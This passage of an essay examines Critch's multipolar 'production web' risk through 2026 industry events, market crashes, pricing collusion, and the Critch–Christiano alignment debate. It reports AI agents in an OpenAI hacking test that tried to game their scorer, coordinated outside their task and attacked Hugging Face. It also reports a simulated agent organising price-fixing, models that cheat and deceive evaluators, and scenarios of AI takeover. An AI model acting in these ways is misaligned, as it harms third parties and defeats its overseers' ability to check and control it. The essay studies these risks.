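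OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of its next model is harder to explain by fear of lawsuits, because the model had not yet reached the public. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the company called off the release in late September after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems for a time and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). So a company in a close race gave up a finished product, though it had commercial reasons too. The model didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised, and few businesses want to buy such a model.

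The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out less than two months later, a few days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI said the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Competition may have shortened the delay, or OpenAI may simply have fixed the faults.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost much ground in the episode. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter *AI #195*, noted that the new Astra matched Anthropic's Fable on one index of AI capabilities and trailed it by three points on another. The payoff of 1 for the firm that holds back alone therefore looks too low for a delay of weeks. The same indexes show every company roughly how capable its rivals are, and in the race model, leaders take the fewest precautions when they can see a rival that close.

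People inside the companies also asked for a slower race. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed. Many staff signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes. The article describes executives and researchers who think they can't safely slow down on their own and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

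Critch's directors want the same thing, but wanting it changes nothing by itself. Signing a public call to slow down is easy and leaves each company's incentives as they were. Some executives may also support regulation because they expect it to hurt their rivals more than their own companies. The Washington Post found that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after these calls.

After three years of work on early-stage model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". In *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, Sharma and Monalisa use his account to describe a race that is irresponsible as a whole even though each company can consider itself responsible. Anthropic can hire another researcher to replace him, and the race will go on at much the same speed unless many others resign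 too.

### Handing decisions over on purpose

Critch's directors give up control reluctantly, but in November 2026 AI executives argued over whether some of their competitors wanted to give it up. ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that Altman wrote that people should always control the future and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Later that month Axios reported, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees close to Amodei believed humans will and should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises that report and Anthropic's reply that Amodei has consistently supported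 human supervision.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted this, and it also covers his earlier remarks. In February he told The New York Times that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and in late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders who order humans about. These remarks are compatible with his denial, because he could predict that AI will lead people without recommending it, and could want AI to make some medical decisions without wanting it to govern.

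Amodei drew a similar line in a statement that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes. He said that turning government over to AI would be a bad idea, but that having it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish is a different matter. Critch's board falls between these cases. Each contract it lets the system sign is an ordinary task, but together the contracts amount to running the company, so a board could hand over every decision without ever voting to hand over control.

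Everyone in the dispute opposed giving up control of the future, at least in public. This is only limited reassurance, because the directors in the two-firm game oppose it too. Altman came closest to addressing the problem when he said that to prevent a handover, companies would have to account for competitive pressure and for both accidental and intentional transfers of control. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know people don't want a handover but have no better plan.

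Political pressure may push the other way. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic's competitors privately worry that talk of ceding control will provoke a political backlash. A company could suffer if customers or voters suspect it of wanting to hand over control. That risk would make open delegation less attractive, but it would do less to discourage quieter steps, such as a board cancelling a meeting.

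The choice of whether to keep people involved is most pressing where AI systems help build their successors. Amodei said that "we may want limits" on this process and that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models without meaningful human supervision, but he didn't say where the limits should be. Anthropic said in its stock market listing documents that each version of Claude directly speeds up work on the next, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. If Anthropic keeps people in that process and a rival finds that it can do without them, Anthropic will face competitive pressure to remove them too.

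## What automated markets and groups of AI agents have done so far

Stock exchanges let software take over trading decisions long before AI companies had to choose whether to keep people involved. On 6 May 2010, trading programs in the United States together caused a crash that nobody had programmed them to cause and that no news explained. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of it in the next fifteen.

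### The crash of 6 May 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the two American market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, traces that day's crash to one large sale. On an afternoon when traders were nervous and buyers were few, a mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against further losses. E-minis rise and fall with the S&P 500 share index, so selling them earns money when the market drops. The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

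Trading volume is a poor measure of how much people want to buy. If 1,000 contracts pass through five traders who each want to get rid of them, the recorded volume is 5,000, and the program, which sells in proportion to volume, sells another 450 contracts instead of 90. Regulators found a similar pattern in one 14-second stretch, when the fastest trading firms bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By the end, buyers' standing orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

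In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before, and found that the fastest traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. These firms and the slower market makers earn money by buying and selling within the day, so they avoid holding many contracts. Their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

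Nobody led the crash, but the mutual fund company contributed much more to it than anyone else. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, played this down by pointing out that the company's 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the company was selling. But CME Group had an interest in defending its market, and the percentages are weak evidence of a small role if much of the volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth.

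In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) looked at every order, including those that never led to a trade. They concluded that the unsettled market, together with the size and manner of the sale, was enough to explain the crash. The US government had by then also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, for "spoofing", which means trying to move the price by placing orders one intends to cancel. Aldrich and colleagues found that orders as far from the current price as his have little or no effect on later prices.

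By the substitution test, removing Sarao would probably not have prevented the crash, while removing the mutual fund company probably would have prevented it that afternoon. Removing one of the many fast-trading firms would hardly have mattered, since the others were doing the same thing. But Aldrich and colleagues also say the market was so close to a tipping point that any of millions of actions that day might have set off a fall. In their simulation, the chance of another crash depends on a market-wide ratio that no single firm controls, the ratio of fast traders who use up the available orders to slower investors who care what companies are worth.

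An automatic safeguard first interrupted the fall at 2:45:28 p.m., when the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, but Aldrich and colleagues are not sure that the pause caused the recovery. They noticed that reports of trades in a fund that follows the same index had been arriving later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the data and returned when they could trust it again, although Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary.

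The pause also covered only one market. After the pause, shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

Regulators then approved a pilot scheme in June 2010 that halted trading in a share if its price moved by 10% or more in five minutes, according to the law firm White & Case. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (Nazareth, 2012) reports that in May 2012 the SEC approved a plan that prevents trades outside a set price band, as well as new versions of the market-wide trading halts.

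People therefore lost control of prices for minutes and took about two years to improve the safeguards. They could regain control and make those improvements because every E-mini trade passed through one exchange, which could stop them all at once, and because regulators had authority over the rest of the market. Hardly anybody wanted the crash to continue. Critch's production web has no central exchange that somebody could pause, and by the end of the scenario a great many people depend on the web.

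### Petrol stations that stopped undercutting each other

Pricing software in German petrol stations had a less dramatic but longer-lasting effect. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened after such software became widely available in 2017. They had detailed price data because German stations must report their price changes, but they had no list of stations that used the software. They inferred which stations used it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as changing prices more often and responding faster to rivals.

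After adopting pricing software, petrol stations with local competitors increased their margins, the difference between what they charge for petrol and what they pay for it, by about 9% on average, while stations without local competitors did not. In areas with exactly two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. The increase began only about a year after both had adopted it, which suggests that the programs needed time to learn.

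An invented example shows why both stations might have to adopt pricing programs. Suppose two stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, earning €10 an hour. One cuts its price by 2 cents and sells 160 litres an hour, earning €12.80. If the other station's manager takes ten hours to respond, the cut brings in an extra €28. If a program matches the cut within five minutes, the gain is only about 23 cents, and both stations then sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents, earning €8 an hour until prices recover. Cutting prices is therefore no longer profitable when both stations respond this quickly, but if only one has the program, it can still profitably undercut its slower rival.

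Better demand forecasting can't easily explain the pattern, because it should also have helped stations without competitors and stations that adopted the software alone. Stations that buy the software might differ from others in ways that also raise margins, such as having better managers. Assad and colleagues tried to rule this out by using adoption across a station's brand, which reflects head office decisions more than local conditions. They still had to infer which stations used the software, and they couldn't see how it worked.

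Simulations had already shown that learning programs can reach high prices without any agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple programs repeatedly set prices in competition with each other. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and couldn't communicate, but they learned to charge more than competing firms normally would. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, which soon made the first cut unprofitable, and both then gradually returned to the higher level.

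Neither the petrol stations nor the simulated firms had a leader. The substitution test gives a different result here than for a large industry, because in a town with two stations the effect disappears if either one stops using the software. It would not matter who owned the stations, though, as long as both used software that behaved the same way.

Fuel price increases caused by pricing software are legally harder to stop than a market crash. Competition law mainly targets agreements between firms, and two programs that respond to each other's prices haven't made one. Station owners have no reason to complain, and drivers may not notice they are paying slightly more. This is still far from losing control of an economy, since owners can switch the software off and a government could ban it or regulate prices.

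### Language models as sellers and fishers

Language models can also set prices without training on the particular market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The prices soon rose above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless differences in the wording of the instructions affected how far they rose, and the researchers found that concern about starting a price war was one cause. A shop owner who wrote such instructions could end up with a pricing policy she never asked for and might not recognise as collusion.

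In a newer test, the models made an explicit agreement. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated vending machines, reported in February 2026 on a version in which several agents compete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, proposed common prices to its competitors, and they raised theirs. This small cartel had a clear leader, and without its proposal prices might have stayed lower, at least until another agent made the same proposal. One simulated case shows that a model can organise price-fixing, but not how often it would in a real market, where a written offer to fix prices would also be evidence in court.

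Other experiments test whether agents can preserve a shared resource. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues put five language-model agents in charge of a lake containing 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, every agent decides how much to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to a limit of 100 tonnes, so each agent can catch 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. Most of the 15 models failed to sustain the fish stock, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when they could talk to each other and when each was asked to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it planned to.

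A single greedy agent can empty the lake. Suppose the lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish, and each month four agents catch 10 tonnes each while the fifth catches 30. After the first month's catch, 30 tonnes remain, which grow to 60. In the second month the agents try to catch 70 tonnes, which empties the lake. Replacing the greedy agent with one that catches 10 tonnes would save the fish. But in most of the failed runs the agents were copies of the same model, so replacing one with another copy would not have helped.

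In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found signs that reasoning models, which reason more carefully before they answer, cooperate less than ordinary language models. Their agents could contribute to a common fund that benefited everyone and could pay to punish those who didn't contribute. Some ordinary models kept up a high level of cooperation, while OpenAI's o1 series of reasoning models struggled to do so. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would behave, but they do suggest that cooperation doesn't automatically improve as reasoning does.

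Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide for organisations that use groups of AI agents. They list conflict between individual and collective interests as a danger even when one organisation runs all the agents. The guide does not cover markets in which different companies run the agents, which are the markets that matter most for Critch's argument.

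In all of these experiments, the researchers decided when the simulation ended, and nobody outside depended on the result. The experiments show how a group of agents can reach an outcome that nobody wants, but they can't show whether people could intervene in a real economy.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened outside a simulation and harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and records.

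OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. Each was supposed to work alone on its own practice target, using one specified weakness. According to the test's designers, about 30% to 40% of the targets couldn't be beaten that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave each other messages. The first message on what became the main message board asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

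No one instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were trying to trick the program that would score their tests, and were looking for information at Hugging Face about how that program worked. They were also wrong about the program, which didn't run the check they were trying to get around.

The group soon divided up the work. An agent with a large remaining computation budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and began assigning work. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. Some agents became recruiters and persuaded others with little budget left to try experiments that might ruin their own test results. The agents also developed rules for shared files, including calls to "hold" or "veto" a change. The rules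 didn't always work, and one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal.

So the group had coordinators but didn't depend on a single leader. The agent that handed out so many assignments was not a main coordinator of the attack, and it seems to have lost interest when the attack didn't help with its plans. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in quickly, without much persuading.

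The message board would probably have appeared even if any one agent had been missing. OpenAI erased an earlier board on 6 July, when it replaced the system the agents were using to communicate, and two days later agents in the new test were exchanging messages again. The agent that founded the main board didn't know that others had started a different one a few hours before. The attack may have depended more on individuals. One agent found a way in, another confirmed that it worked, and hundreds then stopped what they were doing to join. Without the first agent, the attack might have come later or not at all, although many others were also searching for a way in. In the Uber crash too, the particular event depended more on a few participants than the general tendency did.

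About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. This helps explain why they were so easy to replace. Even agents from different companies may be more alike than they seem. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time. If thousands of automated firms ran on a handful of similar models, replacing one firm's management with another's might change very little.

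Reid and colleagues' warning about collections of safe agents doesn't fit this case well, because the agents weren't individually safe. In their recorded reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway, partly to help their "peers". The incident shows that a large group can form and organise itself without a plan, but not that well-behaved agents would do the same.

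Around 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the group shut them down, but don't know what. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, which ended the attack. A later set of agents found the message board again and copied some of the habits they found there, and agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The board kept recovering because OpenAI kept starting new agents that could reach it.

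The account has important gaps. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say they disclosed any removal that mattered to their conclusions. The records were far too long for the three researchers to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that took the researchers some time to catch.

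The attack was a serious failure of control, but very far from a lasting one. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off. They had no income, couldn't buy more computing power and couldn't start copies of themselves when OpenAI's test ended. Nobody's livelihood depended on them, and OpenAI lost some test results by shutting them down. A group of agents would be much harder to stop if people would lose income when it was switched off. The German petrol stations already stood to lose money in this way, though their software only set prices.

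## Whether the outcome requires misaligned AI systems

OpenAI's agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was wrong, so better-behaved agents might have left it alone. In 2021, several readers made a similar point about the production web in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. They argued that the catastrophe in Critch's stories could only happen if the AI systems were failing the people they work for. If the readers are right, building AI systems that reliably do what their principals want would also prevent most of the disempowerment Critch describes.

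The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy wrote that the management assistants and DAOs are not aligned with their own users or owners. She considered these ordinary alignment failures and didn't see why they called for a new kind of technical research. She did see other reasons for extra research in a multipolar world. AI systems that faithfully serve different people might still harm all of those people by competing, as fishing crews do when each tries to catch the fish before the others. Aligned systems might also have to compete with misaligned ones already on the market, and precautions that made them less capable would put them at a disadvantage. Kosoy suspected that some disadvantage is unavoidable and that aligned systems would therefore need a considerable head start.

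Critch asked in reply how she knew that the systems were misaligned, and whether she had inferred it from the bad ending. He invited her to pick one decision by one system, and offered to explain how a well-aligned system could have made it. A bad result doesn't prove that anyone disobeyed, since in the game where two firms drop their check-ins, both boards end up worse off even though their AI systems do exactly as the boards say. But his challenge is hard to take up because the stories describe what whole industries do over years, and rarely a particular decision by one system.

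### What an aligned company would do with its money

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method used for ChatGPT, agreed that competition would push companies to automate, trade with each other and produce as efficiently as they could. But he argued that aligned companies would do all of this too, and he couldn't find the point in the stories of AI-run firms disempowering humanity at which an aligned company uses its resources against its own shareholders.

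In Critch's stories, the machines keep getting factories and electricity while people run out of food and oxygen. Christiano thought that aligned systems would put the same effort into securing what people need. Suppose an AI system runs a steel company owned by a teachers' pension fund. It replaces all its staff with robots, sells steel to other automated companies and doubles its profits. The fund can still tell it to pay dividends, and the teachers can spend them on food. If farmland became so scarce that the teachers were going hungry, an aligned system would buy fields, because a field would be worth more to them than another furnace.

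Christiano added that the argument seemed to apply equally to people who trade with each other today. They also produce a great deal, and those who produce more gain influence, yet most of what they make ends up as something people want. Critch answered that many people already feel that employers and institutions use them in ways unrelated to their values, and that society is on a slippery slope. Christiano thought this showed only that the economy serves owners, managers and skilled workers better than others. He considered that an important complaint, but a different one from companies failing their shareholders.

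The difference also limits his own argument, because a perfectly aligned steel company would look after the teachers but owe nothing to a neighbour with no pension or shares. Such people would depend on the owners' generosity or on a government that taxes the owners.

Another reader pointed out that raising a company's share price is not the same as benefiting its shareholders. A company can become more valuable by polluting the water its shareholders drink, and someone who owns shares in two rivals may lose money when one ruins the other. A board could therefore give its AI system the wrong instruction and suffer when the system carries it out. But a system that pollutes the water while knowing that the shareholders don't want to drink polluted water is not intent-aligned.

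### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch objected that Christiano was using "aligned" as a yes-or-no property. He preferred to ask how aligned a system is, and he thought it unsafe to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were 1. For example, 0.9999 to the power of a million is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, while 1 to the same power is still 1.

Applied to a company, this arithmetic describes a system that loses 0.01% of its remaining alignment with every decision and never regains it. The system would keep 99% of its original alignment after 100 decisions but only 37% after 10,000. If the faults didn't build on each other, a system that made one bad decision in every 10,000 would make about 100 in a million, and a large company could probably survive most of them. A board could also keep the system's alignment from falling below 99% by fully restoring it after every 100 decisions, but the boards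 in Critch's scenario are giving up this kind of correction.

Critch also considered whether a sufficiently well-aligned system would correct its own mistakes. He doubted that a wide range of systems could do so, or that anyone could define that range without considering how a system's principal bargains with other people.

In Critch's account, alignment declines because boards knowingly trade it for speed. Companies manage to agree on simple goals, such as more production, but not on complicated ones, such as safeguarding what people value. Critch preferred to call the resulting companies "imperfectly aligned" but was willing to say "misaligned".

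Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees, but he denied that the systems in the stories are only slightly misaligned. He argued that they know they could do something much better for their principals and don't care. He considered a system that keeps its board happy with each decision while drifting further and further from what the board really wants to be a standard example of misalignment. He expected the same result if the world had made no progress on alignment at all.

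Critch's AI chief executive gives its board only a mild warning, that the directors will like fewer of its decisions. Christiano expected an aligned one to warn the board that the company was heading for a catastrophe. Similarly, a client might ask her financial adviser to stop phoning before every trade so that he can trade faster, even though he will make some trades she would have refused. A loyal adviser would still phone if he saw that her savings would be gone within a year. Directors might ignore the mild warning for the sake of speed. They would have strong reason to act on the serious one, although a single board might not be able to stop the other companies.

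One reader guessed that the underlying disagreement between Critch and Christiano was about how hard check-ins would become. The reader took Critch to expect that a small team could complete one in a couple of days. A system that goes without check-ins would then be only slightly misaligned at first, and boards would skip them because even two days is too slow. The reader took Christiano to expect that a check-in would take a large part of the human effort that went into training the system, which would mean the system was badly misaligned to begin with.

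Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, gives a reason to expect check-ins to become harder. AI systems will have seen far more data about their field than any person, and there will be a great many of them, thinking very quickly. Today, people who deploy a system often have to understand its field quite well, but AI may take over deployment too. Directors who no longer understand their own industry can't easily judge in two days whether the system is still serving them.

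### Two nearly aligned systems

Another commenter suggested an example that might fit Critch's view. In the example, two AI systems each give 90% of the weight in their goals to human values and 10% to their own control of resources. The only stable outcome is that they compete ruthlessly and make the Earth uninhabitable.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Human welfare starts at 4. If one of two systems seizes land, it takes 20 units of resources from the other and lowers human welfare by 2. Its score changes by 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 20 = +0.2, so it seizes the land. The other system does the same. The seizures cancel out, so neither system gains resources, and human welfare falls to zero.

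If the weight on human values were 95%, seizing the land would lower a system's score by 0.9, so neither system would seize it. Christiano's remedy works here, but the necessary weight rises with the stakes. If each system could seize 200 units, even a 99% weight would not stop them. An agreement between the systems, which is closer to Critch's remedy, would work at any of these weights because both do better if neither seizes anything.

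The commenter who suggested the example had doubts about it. Systems that choose their actions by predicting what people would approve of wouldn't compete in this way, because people wouldn't approve. A system that is bad at making agreements would probably also be bad at acquiring resources, and so would be a less dangerous competitor.

Well-aligned AI chief executives might arrange a truce themselves. One reader imagined several of them independently explaining the danger to their boards, proposing an agreement and then approaching the other companies. Kosoy suggested that people could ask the first aligned systems to design cooperative ones. She thought even uncooperative systems would have a reason to become cooperative if there was a small chance that others would do the same.

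Critch accepted that a very well-aligned system might change itself in this way for its users' sake, but he didn't want to rely on it. He thought giving each person an AI system that pursues their wishes could make society less stable, because people would fight over what the systems were doing and whether it was fair. He wanted developers to make systems transparent and visibly fair to outsiders from the start. His caution makes most sense early on, when AI systems can already speed up business but can't yet negotiate an agreement among hundreds of companies. Kosoy's suggestion looks stronger if they learn to negotiate such agreements before boards give up their check-ins.

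### Governments with honest advisers

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, considered governments rather than boards. By his figures in 2021, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, of a world total of over $130 trillion. Their share of the AI and computing industries was even larger. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons.

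Shulman argued that if alignment works well enough that governments' AI advisers won't lie about an approaching extinction, the advisers will tell the leaders of every major power that they are likely to die along with everyone else. A bargain is feasible because only a few powers would have to agree, and they are rich enough to slow down and still stay ahead of smaller countries. He compared the leaders' motive to the fear of nuclear war, which is much stronger than the altruism that ideal climate policy would require.

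Shulman's argument that aligned AI advisers would warn leaders is a good answer to version 1c of the production web, in which countries relax their rules to attract automated companies. It works best if the warning comes early and concerns extinction. If advisers predicted only that citizens would slowly lose their influence, leaders would have a weaker motive to act, and some might welcome that. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He saw another exception if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could block them.

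A commenter adapted Critch's flash war to show how sincere AI advisers could still cause a disaster. In this scenario, leaders wrongly believe that AI systems are excellent strategists and hand them most military decisions. The systems threaten automatic retaliation, tell the leaders about the threats and persuade them, in good faith, that this is the best strategy. When something triggers the retaliation, the war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide that their best hope is to leave the systems in charge.

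Shulman mainly doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much control to such incompetent systems. If AI is powerful enough for governments to let it launch nuclear weapons without human direction, he expected it to be reasonably good at forecasting the risk of doing so. The commenter was less certain, because leaders might see the systems outperform people in many fields and wrongly assume they are good at this one too. Governments have also trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even if leaders could take back control, they might be afraid to do so in the middle of a war.

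The argument depends on whether AI systems will become good at judging their own limits before governments trust them with weapons. Intent alignment does not guarantee this, because a system can sincerely try to help and still be overconfident. Testing AI advisers on military forecasts would address the problem directly, but there are no past cases to test them on because a war of this kind has never happened.

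Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that American and Chinese cultures wouldn't compete by giving up control over their AI. In 2021, Critch's own estimate was a probability of at least 10% that two or more cultures would gradually give up control over their technology this century until humanity died out against its will. He gave at most about 3% to one actor taking over the world, and showed no calculation for either figure. He said both had fallen considerably over about three years because computer scientists had become more open to discussing bad outcomes and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

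Shulman thought that reasonably effective alignment of each system with its own principal would remove "a supermajority of the risk". He considered competition the main reason anyone would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. For example, one company might skip the expense of aligning its systems and take business from those that pay it. But better alignment methods would reduce that expense, and so the temptation to skip it.

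### Christiano's failure story

Safety researchers often divide the alignment of a trained system into an outer problem, choosing a training objective that captures what people want, and an inner problem, making sure the system really pursues that objective. In Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, published on 7 April 2021, the inner problem turns out to be surprisingly small and society handles AI more competently than he expected, but things still end badly.

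People reward AI systems for results that look good, and the systems learn to make bad results look good. People respond by investing in better ways to measure what is happening, so that they can reward the right things and are harder to fool. This helps for a while, but AI systems do a growing share of all work, and human checking can't keep up. Eventually the systems can deceive every sensor, and by the time nobody can tell a good world from one that only appears good, humans are dead or disempowered.

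Christiano's story looks much like Critch's production web, and one reader who summarised both found them quite similar. Christiano insisted that they differ because every machine in his story is misaligned, and none is trying to help people and failing because of how it interacts with the others. A training method that produced honest systems would therefore remove the cause. Critch's systems carry out instructions that their boards would rather not give, so training one system better would not remove the pressure on its board.

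Christiano's story also suggests a limit to Critch's remedy of reducing competitive pressure. One commenter described the hope behind that remedy as safety through constant vigilance, in which institutions have enough time and authority to keep imperfect systems in check. The society in the story tries this, and it works until the systems learn to fool their inspectors, after which extra time for inspections helps much less. But Christiano didn't present the story as his forecast. He placed it at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile for each of its main assumptions, and he expected people to have much more time to work on the problem in reality.

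### What each side has to assume

Kosoy and Christiano have to assume that an aligned system would warn its principal of a disaster it can foresee, even if the principal has told it to hurry, and that the principal could still redirect the company's resources after the warning. If both are true, a company that uses up its shareholders' drinking water must be misaligned. Shulman also has to assume that the major powers would hear the warning while they could still force a halt, and would then agree on one.

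Critch has to assume that companies will make their AI systems obedient enough to run a business but not good enough at warning people or making agreements to prevent the outcome. He also has to assume that boards will keep accepting small losses of control, and that the companies that do so will gain enough to outgrow the rest. Christiano doubted this last assumption because he thought looking after people would cost very little.

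One of Critch's later examples doesn't require AI systems to fail their principals. A group in one of two rival cultures comes to value efficient production above human welfare, and its AI systems serve it faithfully. The group makes its culture more productive, so the rival culture lets a similar group grow. Eventually the members of both groups lose control too. The conflict is between people, so aligning each system with its own principal wouldn't resolve it. Critch described the production web as misaligned with human culture as a whole, even though each part serves the people who deal with it well enough that they let it continue.

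Critch and Christiano also disagreed about whether companies would solve alignment for their own commercial reasons. Critch believed that companies release a system once it reaches a certain level of reliability. If better research lets a company reach 99% reliability in 2027 instead of 2029, the product comes out two years earlier but is no more reliable. He therefore thought most additional researchers should work on bargaining and cooperation, though he didn't want existing alignment researchers to switch. Another commenter suggested that companies weigh reliability against speed. For example, a company might release a product once its scores for the two add up to 15. If research raised reliability from 8 to 9, the company could accept a speed of 6 instead of 7, and the released product would be safer. Critch thought that in practice reliability matters far more than anything else.

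Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment at the time, so a few more could make a large proportional difference, and that AI might progress too fast for a late start. He also warned that customers would be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that appeared to do a good job and passed the best audits people could understand.

Evidence since then supports parts of both views. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised. This fits Critch's claim that companies hold back unreliable products. But a test can only measure the reliability a system shows. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, report that current training methods produce models that will cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores. Developers who penalise cheating sometimes get models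 that cheat more cleverly. This is close to the mechanism in Christiano's 2021 story, and it means a release threshold could favour models that hide their cheating well.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough to keep AI systems under human control. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. If they are right that individual systems are becoming manageable, Critch's premise becomes more plausible, and the remaining danger lies more in what the systems' owners ask them to do.

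Stephen Casper, a Harvard specialist in AI governance, goes further than Critch, who considered work on alignment and work on cooperation complementary. Casper told Shapira, in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, that he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He worries less about a rogue superintelligence than about a handful of companies that use very powerful AI and leave the public enfeebled, and systems that obeyed those companies perfectly would only strengthen them.

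Christiano has become more alarmed about misaligned systems. In December 2021 he told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the possibility of failing to align AI made the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He expected a complete failure to destroy nearly all of the future's value. In November 2026 he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. The two figures measure different things, because the first is an average loss across success and failure, while the second is the probability of a takeover if nobody slows down. Still, according to Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he now sees a severe risk within 6 to 12 months.

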